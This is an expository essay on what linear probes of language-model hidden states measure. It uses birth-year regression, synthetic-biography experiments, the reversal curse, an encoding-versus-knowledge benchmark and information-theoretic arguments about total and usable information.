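# What linear probes measure: encoded information, extractable information, and knowledge of a domain

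## How a linear probe works, and two claims made for it

A probe is a small predictive model that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger model, here a language model. The language model converts text into long lists of numbers on the way to its output. A probe takes one such list and predicts a fact from it, such as whether a word is a noun, where a city is, or when a person was born. If the probe predicts well for people or cities that were not in its training data, researchers usually conclude that the language model has learned something about birth dates or geography, but that conclusion is less secure than it looks. Belinkov warns in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that it is not obvious what can be inferred from a good score.

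### The numbers inside a language model

Language models like those behind chatbots compute the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They do this using their parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same whatever text the model later receives. Llama 2 13B, a model Meta released for download, has 13 billion parameters. Whatever a model has learned is stored in its parameters, because nothing else carries over from training.

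The model processes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position, it computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the hidden state, or activation. Hidden states depend on both the parameters and the input, so replacing "Albert Einstein" with "Marie Curie" in the input changes the hidden states but not the parameters. A probe uses only hidden states, so the parameters affect it only through the hidden states they produce for a particular input.

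In Belinkov's notation, the original model is a function *f* that maps an input *x* to an output, and *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* is what the model has computed by layer *l*. The probe is a second function, *g*, that maps *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* to a property *z*. Researchers train *f* once, freeze it, and then train *g* on a separate dataset of inputs labeled for *z*. The resulting score depends on the model, the model's training data, the probe, and the probe's training data.

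Belinkov traces the idea to two studies from 2015, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from static word vectors (one fixed vector per word, regardless of context). Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version and called it a "probe" for short. They started from the fact that the last step of a typical deep network is itself a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums and compares them. The earlier layers bring the data into a form that this classifier can use. To find out whether this happens suddenly or gradually, Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier to every layer and measured how well each one did. They blocked the probes' training signal from passing back into the network so that the probes would not alter it. After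 a small network had been trained to classify images of handwritten digits, the probes' error on test images fell at almost every layer from input to output.

Probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. Most of it concerned language, testing whether a classifier could recover properties such as syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. Researchers later probed for facts about the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on several Llama 2 models to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of people, artworks and news headlines. The experiment that follows is based directly on their study.

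### Predicting birth years from names

The experiment comes from *Probing LLMs for a World Model*, which the data scientist Sinan Ozdemir published in the newsletter AI Office Hours on April 25, 2024. Ozdemir wanted to recreate part of Gurnee and Tegmark's work for a textbook and needed a large set of people with known dates.

The set came from Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues (2022), *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD*. They merged Wikidata, a structured database, with seven language editions of Wikipedia and checked the sources against one another. The merged database covers 2.29 million people, about 30 percent of whom are absent from the English edition. Laouenan and colleagues found very few errors for the best-documented people and an error rate of around 1 percent for the most obscure. The labels suit Ozdemir's study of what language models retain about people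 mentioned in web text, because Wikipedia is a large source of such text.

The procedure starts with a prompt, which in its simplest form is only a name, such as "Albert Einstein". For Llama 2 13B, Ozdemir also tried putting "basic information about" before the name. The prompt contains no request for a date, and the procedure does not use any text the model might write in response.

Next comes a single forward pass, which is one run of the input through all the layers. From this pass Ozdemir keeps the hidden state of the final token at a few chosen layers: the first, the middle and the last. The choice of the final token follows from how models like Llama work. They process text from left to right, so the hidden state at each position can depend only on the tokens up to that point. At "Albert", nothing yet distinguishes the physicist from any other Albert. Only the last position can reflect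 the whole name. (BERT, an older type of model that Ozdemir also probed, processes text in both directions and has a reserved token whose vector can stand for the entire input. For BERT models, Ozdemir took that one.)

The person is now a list of several thousand numbers. In the Llama 2 family the length of the list runs from 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 8,192 in the 70-billion one, with the 13-billion model between them. Linear regression turns the list into a year. With *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h<sub>d</sub>* for the coordinates of the hidden state, the prediction is

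$$\hat{y} = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d + b$$

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are the probe's own numbers, quite separate from the parameters of the language model. One set of weights has to serve everybody. If raising the 300th coordinate adds two years to the prediction for Einstein, then the same rise adds two years for Cleopatra. Fitting the probe means finding the weights that make the squared differences between predicted and true years as small as possible over the people in the training data.

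A regression with thousands of weights is flexible enough to cause trouble. With as many weights as people, it can generally reproduce any list of years exactly, including an invented one. Researchers have two standard protections against this. One is to score the probe on held-out data, meaning people whom they kept out of the fitting altogether. The other is ridge regression, which adds a charge for large weights. Gurnee and Tegmark used both. Their formula for the ridge probe is

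$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_2^2 = (A^{T}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{T}Y$$

*A* is a table with one row per person and one column per coordinate of the hidden state, *Y* holds the true values, *W* holds the weights, and *I* is the identity matrix. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second is the sum of the squared weights times λ, which sets how heavily large weights are penalized. With λ at zero, this is ordinary regression. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the probe is less able to fit noise in the training data. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by cross-validation, repeatedly leaving one case out of the training data and checking how well a probe trained on the rest predicted it. For any λ above zero, the formula has exactly one solution, so two researchers with the same hidden states, labels and λ will get the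 same probe.

Ozdemir's post describes its method only as "linear regression". It doesn't give the number of people in the regression or a split between training and held-out data, so readers can't tell from the post whether its scores are held-out scores. This matters because a flexible regression can score very well on the data used to fit it.

Ozdemir fitted the regression to four targets. The first two were the years of birth and death, with the sample limited to people who had died. The third was Wikipedia readership, measured as average yearly page views across all language editions from 2015 to 2018, which Ozdemir treats as a weak signal of fame. The fourth was a column of random numbers, a control that the regression should fail to predict.

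### What an error of 80 years amounts to

Two measures describe how well such a regression does. Root-mean-square error, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared miss:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is easy to read because it is in years, but squaring the errors gives large ones a lot of influence. A probe that predicted the right year for 99 out of 100 people and missed the last by 800 years would have an RMSE of 80 years.

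The other measure, R², compares the probe with a rival that ignores the hidden states and gives the same answer, the average year ȳ, for every person:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

R² is the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the target's average scores 0. On held-out data, R² can fall below 0 if the probe's predictions are worse than that.

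For the middle layer of Llama 2 13B, with the longer prompt, Ozdemir reports an R² above 0.5 for both birth year and death year, with an RMSE of 80 years. The R² was 0.32 for readership and 0 for the random numbers.

The post calls the results for birth and death years surprisingly strong. A little arithmetic gives a better sense of their size. Always guessing the average produces an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the years, the ordinary measure of their spread. Call it *s*. The two measures then have a simple relation:

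$$\text{RMSE} = s\sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

With an error of 80 years and an R² of 0.5, *s* is about 113 years. Someone who knew only the sample's average birth year, and guessed it for everyone, would be off by 113 years on this measure. The probe is off by 80, so it removes 33 years, or 29 percent, of the error. "Half the variance" sounds like more than that because variance is in squared years. By the same relation, R² has to pass 0.55 before the error falls by a third, and reach 0.75 before it falls by half. The readership probe, with an R² of 0.32, removes less than a fifth.

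At least three quarters of any set of numbers lie within two standard deviations of their average. Since the standard deviation here is 113 years, at least three quarters of the people in the sample fall within a band of about 450 years, while the whole database spans about 5,500. For most of the sample, then, the probe has to make the fairly fine distinction between one century and the next, and an error of 80 years is a modest success. Ozdemir says plainly that none of the probes are "good" predictors of birth and death years.

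Other choices can give a very different R². Gurnee and Tegmark also probed a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters for the death years of historical figures. They used a different collection of about 37,500 people who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, took the hidden state from 60 percent of the way through the layers, and fitted a ridge regression. Their R² on held-out people was 0.80, which corresponds to removing more than half of the error. Because R² is relative to the spread of the sample, and the two samples have different spreads, the gap between 0.5 and 0.8 can't be read as a difference in what the two models had learned.

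### Two claims about what the score means

Ozdemir acknowledges that the predictions are poor, but makes two claims about why the exercise is still interesting.

One claim appears in the caption to a diagram of the method, where Ozdemir writes that probing reveals "how much information is locked away with the parameters of a model" and whether an external process, here the regression, can extract it. On this view, the information was in the language model before the regression was fitted, and R² indicates how much of it can be extracted.

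Ozdemir's second claim is that the goal of probing is "an evaluation of a model as a whole in particular domains". He writes that it should not replace the usual kind of evaluation, which sets a model a task and grades its output, for example by asking for a thousand birth years and counting the correct ones. The post does not define a domain, but in its example the domain is biographical facts about notable people. In principle, the same procedure would apply to any subject with a table of facts to regress on. A domain score in this sense is a probe's score on a sample of facts from one subject area, read as a measure of how well the model knows that area. The post's distinction between domain and task is a little unclear, since the sentence after the quoted one describes remembering what one has read as a relatively generic "task".

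Ozdemir immediately applies the second claim, using R² to rank 15 models, calculate how many parameters each of three models needs per unit of R², and compare models on arithmetic word problems. The publisher's description of Ozdemir's textbook, *Quick Start Guide to Large Language Models* (second edition, October 2024), lists probing alongside benchmarking and evaluation frameworks as a way to diagnose models. A reader of either text could reasonably conclude that probe scores are worth consulting when choosing a model.

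Both claims rest on words that researchers have used loosely. Belinkov collects examples from earlier literature in which a good score supposedly shows the "quality" of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without a precise definition of these terms. Ozdemir describes information as "locked away", "encoded", "retained" and "retrieved", and treats these as much the same thing. But in Ozdemir's own results, the base version of Llama 2 13B scored higher when the prompt was "basic information about" a person than when it was the name alone, and Ozdemir concludes that prompting can greatly change how much information one retrieves. The parameters were identical in both cases, which makes it hard to accept that "encoded" and "retrieved" mean much the same thing.

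When a linear regression predicts birth years from a language model's hidden states, does its success show what the model has encoded, or only what a linear regression can extract? And if a model scores high on a sample of facts from history or regional economics, does that score measure its knowledge of the domain?

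## Stored in the parameters, present in a hidden state, given in an answer

A language model may store the fact that Albert Einstein was born in 1879 in its parameters, carry it in a hidden state, or give it in an answer. If the fact is in the parameters, it is there regardless of the prompt. A hidden state may carry it at some layer and token position while the model processes a particular prompt. A probe reads only the hidden state, so its score depends on the prompt, the layer and the token position as well as the parameters. The longer prompt in AI Office Hours showed how much the wording can matter, and the choice of layer or position can matter just as much.

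This makes a probe's failure hard to interpret. Roughly, the parameters hold Einstein's birth year if some prompt that doesn't contain the year would bring it out. Probing the bare name tests only one such prompt, at one layer and one position. Another prompt might work, and nobody can try them all. Correct answers also need careful interpretation, because a model that can answer "When was Einstein born?" may still fail on "Which physicist was born in Ulm on March 14, 1879?"

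The psychologists Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) made much the same distinction for human memory, between a word's availability and its accessibility. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) applies their terms to language models.

### Biographies that a model could recite

When a model trained on web text correctly answers a question about Abraham Lincoln, it is hard to tell whether it drew on a biography of him or whether its training data contained that question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They drew the first five attributes at random and independently of one another, from lists that included 300 universities and 263 employers. The work city was determined by the employer's headquarters. Each person had one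 biography of six sentences, always in the same order, with the name only in the first sentence.

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 540 passes through these biographies. Given a biography up to the point where an attribute began, the model predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99 percent of the time. Next they trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as which company Anya Briar Forger worked for. On the same questions about the other half, whose biographies it could also recite, the model averaged 9.7 percent accuracy.

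The birth dates, which always came straight after the name, raise that figure. The model got 33 percent of them right but averaged only about 5 percent on the other five attributes. Answering "New York" every time would get 13.7 percent of the work cities right. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes through the data, failed in the same way.

What did help was changing the text. Allen-Zhu and Li kept the people and their attributes the same, and varied how many biographies each person had and how they were written:

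| Training text for each person | Accuracy on questions about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One biography, random sentence order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed sentence order | 41% |
| Five wordings, random sentence order | 96.6% |

Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also raised accuracy on questions about the other half, to 86.6 percent with one fixed-order biography per person.

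### When an attribute becomes attached to a name

To see what had changed inside the model, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes at six positions in each biography, one just before each attribute. Each probe applied a linear classifier to the last layer's hidden state and could also slightly adjust the vectors that represent the input tokens.

In the model trained on one fixed-order biography per person, the probe for the employer had 2.4 percent accuracy at the position just before the person's major, compared with about 1.5 percent for always guessing the most common employer. One sentence later, just before the employer itself, the probe had 99.5 percent accuracy. The model's parameters and the probed layer were the same at both positions.

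Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the model had learned to predict the employer from all the text before it. For example, it had learned that someone born on this date who studied this subject at this university works for Meta. The name alone does not trigger the prediction, so the model fails to answer a question that supplies only the name. The model trained on five shuffled wordings, by contrast, had linked the attributes to the name, and the probes scored nearly 100 percent for all six at the earliest position, before the text had revealed any of them.

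Another of their probes is close to Ozdemir's procedure. The input was only a person's full name, and the probe read the hidden state at the end of it. The probe's accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions. Someone who had only this probe would have concluded that the single-biography model had learned almost nothing about employers, even though it could recite them. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried making the position-based probes more flexible by letting them make small changes to the model's attention weights, but found no significant improvement.

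Whether a model attaches a fact to a name also depends on the rest of its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five shuffled biographies, to a training set in which everybody else had one shuffled biography. Accuracy on questions about everybody else rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their biographies had not changed and the model was trained to answer questions only about celebrities. Plenty of people have many biographies in web text, so a total failure like the one in the first experiment is probably much rarer in commercial models.

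Later training can sometimes make memorized facts usable too. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had eight language models memorize subject-object pairs linked by a meaningless token. After fine-tuning on a small set of meaningful prompts, the models could retrieve what they had memorized when given those prompts. This may have been easier than Allen-Zhu and Li's case because each object was tied directly to its subject, with no biography in between for the model to rely on.

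### The reversal curse

A model can also recall a fact when asked in one direction but fail when asked in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model gave the correct name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the name came first, the figures were 50 percent in the trained direction and 0 percent in reverse.

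When prompted with a description it had seen only after the name in training, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Paraphrasing the training sentences did not help. But models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. It identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because Berglund and colleagues did not know what GPT-4's training data contained. But in controlled experiments with synthetic data, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) also found virtually zero accuracy on reversed searches, even for facts the model had stored perfectly (*Physics of Language Models*,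 Part 3.2).

The parameters may contain nothing that leads from the description to the name, even though another prompt elicits the fact. In that case, the failure would not be one of recall. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on one direction leaves the block of weights needed for the other direction at exactly zero. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examines training methods that enable models to answer reversed questions. Even with these methods, the internal representations of "A > B" and "B < A" stay far apart, which suggests that the model has stored two entries rather than one fact that it can use both ways.

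On this evidence, saying that the parameters hold the fact is less precise than saying they hold something like a set of mappings from certain inputs to certain outputs. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports something similar for question formats, with evidence that models store ordinary pretrained facts in task-specific ways.

### Defining "encoded" by what a model can complete

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one in which it probably appeared during training. This definition doesn't require looking inside the model. The paper's title refers to the two explanations for a wrong answer, that the fact is missing (empty shelves) or that it is there but the model can't get to it (lost keys).

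Calderon and colleagues take one of their facts from the Wikipedia page on Love and Money, a band that three former members of Friends Again formed in Glasgow with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test encoding, they either give the model the page's text up to the word before "Bobby Paterson" and ask it to continue, or give it the same text with the last sentence turned into a question about the bassist. To test knowledge, they leave out the text and ask four questions. In two direct questions, phrased differently, they ask who the bassist was, and in two reverse questions they ask which band Paterson formed with the others.

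The model responds to each question eight times. If *c* of the responses are correct and *i* are incorrect, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

With *E<sub>f</sub>* for the two encoding tests of a fact *f*, and *Q<sub>f</sub>* for the four knowledge questions, the definitions are

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

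A model counts as encoding a fact if it reproduces the fact anywhere, because even one success is evidence that the model has stored it. It counts as knowing the fact only if it answers every question about it correctly, because knowledge should survive a change in a question's wording or direction.

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 such facts and ran 13 models on it, collecting more than four million responses. They tested knowledge both with and without "thinking", meaning intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. These are their results for six of the models:

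| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when answering without thinking. Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-read fifth of pages, close to the 99.5 percent for the most-read fifth. But it could recall only 63.3 percent of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6 percent of the popular ones.

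Some of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each encoding or knowledge question, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two encoding tests 99 percent of the time but all four knowledge questions only 66 percent of the time, even with no difference between storage and recall. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect. The direct questions alone give a better idea of the gap that remains. GPT-5 failed the full set of four questions for about 35 percent of the facts it had encoded, and failed the two direct ones for 17 percent. Without the reverse questions, the gap shrinks by roughly half but is still substantial.

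Calderon and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the questions. In this format, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions but struggle to recall it in one. An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt this inference. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on invented facts that put the name first. When given a description, the models produced the right name less than 4 percent of the time, but they picked it from four options 65 to 78 percent of the time.

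The options contain names, so a model trained on sentences that put the name first can go from each name to its description and check which one fits. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the relevant fact before choosing, they usually started with a name. When the training sentences put the description first, the models did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions (22 to 31 percent), although they could answer the same questions without options about 85 to 94 percent of the time. A model that recognizes reversed facts may therefore have stored them in only one direction.

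### What thinking changes

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models had encoded but did not know directly. Thinking does not change the parameters, but the generated text becomes part of the model's input, so later hidden states, including the one that produces the answer, are computed from a longer, more helpful prompt. In this respect, thinking resembles the phrase that Ozdemir put before the name.

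Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning lets models answer simple factual questions that they effectively can't answer otherwise, but that a false statement in the reasoning makes a false answer more likely. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions and found that, by default, they do not do their best reasoning for recall.

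Further training can have a similar effect to thinking. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes facts that a model usually gets wrong but occasionally gets right over many attempts. Rewarding the rare correct answers made the model give them reliably, without showing it any new facts. This is good evidence that a model can encode a fact and still answer wrongly. *From Storage to Access* (2026) treats a model's most probable answer as only a lower bound on what it has encoded.

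### Could the source text give the answer away?

The encoding tests give the model an average of 116 words of Wikipedia text. A model that had never stored the name of Love and Money's bassist might still work it out from the city, the year and the other musicians. Calderon and colleagues would then count the fact as encoded and the model's failure on the question alone as a failure of recall, an error that would favor their main conclusion.

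Two precautions were meant to keep models from guessing the answers. A language model screened the facts and kept only those it judged impossible to guess from the text, and the encoding tests were run with thinking turned off so that a model could not reason its way to an answer in writing. Gemma 3 1B's score of 14.3 percent also shows that fluency isn't enough to work out the answers from the text. But larger models have more background facts to guess from, so encoding scores would rise with size whether the models were remembering or guessing. A model can also combine clues within a single forward pass, without writing anything down.

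The obvious control would be to run the same tests on facts the models could not have seen, such as events after their training data ended, but Calderon and colleagues do not report one. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment does not need this control because they drew each employer independently of everything earlier in the biography, so a model could not infer the employer from that text. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) includes a control in a related test, which gives a model only the first token of the answer and has it produce the rest. To allow for guessing, it compares the correct first token with wrong ones that begin answers of the same type and are equally probable beforehand.

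Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected passages that a model could finish word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still finish about 40 percent of them. Many of these had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and when stricter filters also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent. But these models had to produce 25 exact tokens in a row. A fact in WikiProfile usually needs only a name, a number or a date, which is much easier to guess, so the low figure offers little reassurance there.

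Calderon and colleagues' results limit how much guessing could matter. Thinking recovered fewer than 20 percent of the facts that had failed the encoding tests, far below the rate for encoded facts, so the tests detect something that remains without the source text. The most doubtful cases are facts that a model could complete when given the source text but did not know from the questions alone, even with thinking. These make up 11 percent of all facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 12 percent for GPT-5, and some of them may never have been in the parameters.

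Every choice of prompt for a probe involves the same trade-off. A long passage may bring out facts that a bare name would not, as it did with the employers, but it also gives the model more clues from which to infer the answer. A bare name provides far fewer clues, though it can still suggest when and where its owner lived.

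## Two meanings of "encoded": total information and usable information

For a given prompt, layer and token position, the model produces one hidden state per person. In this research, saying that the hidden state "encodes" the person's birth year can refer to either of two kinds of information. Total information is everything about the year that could be inferred from the hidden state with unlimited computation. Usable information is only the part that a particular kind of probe, such as a linear regression, could extract.

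Researchers still use both meanings. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats a probe's accuracy as a proxy for how accessible the information in a hidden state is. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) defines the available information as total information and takes a probe's performance as a lower bound on it. The choice matters because, if "encoded" means total information, a network with random parameters encodes as much information about birth years as Llama 2 does.

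### Mutual information

The standard measure of total information is mutual information. It builds on entropy, which is the uncertainty about a variable *T* before anyone has looked at anything else:

$$H(T) = -\sum_{t} p(t) \log_2 p(t)$$

The unit is the bit. If a person is equally likely to come from any of four centuries, the entropy is 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions. The mutual information between *T* and a hidden state *R* is the average drop in entropy when the reader learns *R*:

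$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

If the hidden state always narrows the four centuries down to two equally likely ones, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit.

### Why processing adds nothing to the total

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that probing is an attempt to estimate mutual information, and then showed that this makes the purpose of probing hard to see. They were interested in what BERT encodes about grammar, but their argument works equally well for birth years:

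1. The amount that a hidden state encodes about a property is the mutual information between the two.
2. The model computes the hidden state from the input, and nothing else varies, because the parameters are fixed.
3. No function of the input can have more mutual information with the property than the input itself has. This is the data-processing inequality.
4. Different inputs produce different hidden states, so an unlimited reader could work back from the hidden state to the input.

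The first three premises imply that the hidden state encodes no more about the birth year than the name in the prompt does. With the fourth, it encodes exactly as much, because the name is then also a function of the hidden state and the inequality holds in both directions. Writing *S* for the input,

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I(T;S)$$

This holds even though the words "Albert Einstein" contain no date, while the model's parameters may well hold one. Mutual information depends on the true probabilities with which names and years occur together, and the unlimited reader knows those probabilities. In effect, this reader already has a list of who was born when, so the name is enough to look up the year (unless two people share the name). A hidden state can do no more than identify the name. A follow-up paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021),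 traces the odd conclusion to the assumption that the reader knows the true distribution.

Ozdemir's column of random numbers assigns one to each person on a fixed list, so the name determines that number just as it determines the birth year. An unlimited reader with the list could recover either one from the hidden state. Total information therefore can't distinguish a fact the model may have learned from a random number it could not have learned.

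Pimentel and colleagues titled the section containing their proof "You Know Nothing, BERT". They concluded that a perfect probe would reveal something about language, such as how much a word's context determines its part of speech, but nothing about the hidden states being studied.

In theory, BERT's hidden states contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as a static word vector does, because the hidden state identifies the word. But when Pimentel and colleagues trained neural-network probes in 11 languages, their estimate of this information was lower for BERT than for static vectors in six. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained after the probe used BERT, compared with 0.23 after it used static vectors. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set. Even a flexible probe may therefore greatly underestimate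 the total information.

### Different prompts, different hidden states

The fourth premise was an assumption in 2020. Pimentel and colleagues considered it mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, but many researchers thought that language models discard information about their input. Parts of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can indeed turn two different vectors into the same one.

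Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a theorem about transformers that process text from left to right, as Llama and GPT models do. If the parameters start at random values and training takes any finite number of ordinary gradient steps, then with probability one, no two different prompts produce the same final hidden state at the last token.

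The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. Because the network's components are smooth (specifically, real-analytic), this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the parameters that separates the prompts. A random starting point therefore has zero probability of landing in the set. Training doesn't move the parameters there either, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but almost never flattens it.

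The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. It would also fail for a model whose designer gave two tokens identical vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched real models for collisions, meaning different prompts with identical last-token hidden states. They compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions at any layer of any model they tested. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, which produced more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. They also found none in models with heavily rounded parameters. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise concludes that language models are invertible on real inputs, though not on arbitrary vectors.

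Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from hidden states. Their algorithm works through the positions in order, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the hidden state at that position. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs a copy of the model and the hidden states at every position. Recovery from the last hidden state alone is possible in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient method to future work.

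Nikolaou and colleagues infer that missing information is not why a probe fails. That is correct for total information about the prompt, but it also makes a probe's success insignificant. The theorem holds before training as well as after it, so even an untrained network has hidden states that identify every name. An unlimited reader could learn as much about birth years from that network as from Llama 2.

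The result also affects how to read *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, which divides the information in a model's answer by the information available in the hidden state. If hidden states identify prompts, the available information in any model is whatever the prompt contains, so the ratio reflects only how good the answers are. In practice, however, the paper estimates the available information with probes, which are limited in what they can extract.

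### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition so that it depends on the reader. They begin with a set 𝒱 of allowed predictors, which they call a predictive family. Each predictor *f* turns an observation *x* into a probability distribution over the possible values of *Y*, and pays a penalty of −log of the probability that it gave to the true value. A predictor that gave the truth a probability of one half pays 1 bit, and one that gave it a quarter pays 2. The remaining uncertainty is the average penalty of the best predictor in the family:

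$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Usable information is the amount by which access to *X* lowers that penalty, with ∅ standing for no observation:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The family 𝒱 must allow a predictor to ignore *X*, which a linear regression can do by setting its weights to zero. This ensures that usable information is never negative. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

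Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt them. For a reader who can't break the code, they contain almost no usable information. Decryption is only a computation on the messages, so it can't raise their mutual information with the plans. But it raises the usable information for that second reader from about zero to whatever the plain text reveals.

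The data-processing inequality holds for an unlimited reader because that reader could do the processing itself. A limited reader may be unable to, and then gains usable information if the processing has already been done. In a language model, the layers between the prompt and the hidden state do this processing, using parameters set by training. Usable information can therefore differ between a trained network and a random one.

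Papers describe this effect in different words, but the formulas are the same. Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also argue that computation creates information for observers with limited resources. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games using only the rules and games against itself. By the classical measures it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training algorithm are both short. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, say instead that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

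### Two coordinates and their product

A small example separates the two quantities completely. Suppose a hidden state has just two coordinates, *a* and *b*, which are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The property to predict is their product:

| *a* | *b* | *ab* |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product is +1 half of the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can multiply them, so the mutual information between the pair and the product is also 1 bit, the most it could be.

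A linear regression predicts *w*<sub>1</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*b* + *c*. Its mean squared error over the four equally likely cases is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(ab - w_1 a - w_2 b - c)^2\right] = 1 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 + c^2$$

The cross terms all average to zero, so any nonzero weight increases the error. The best regression therefore predicts 0 every time. Its error is 1, equal to the variance of the target, so R² is 0.

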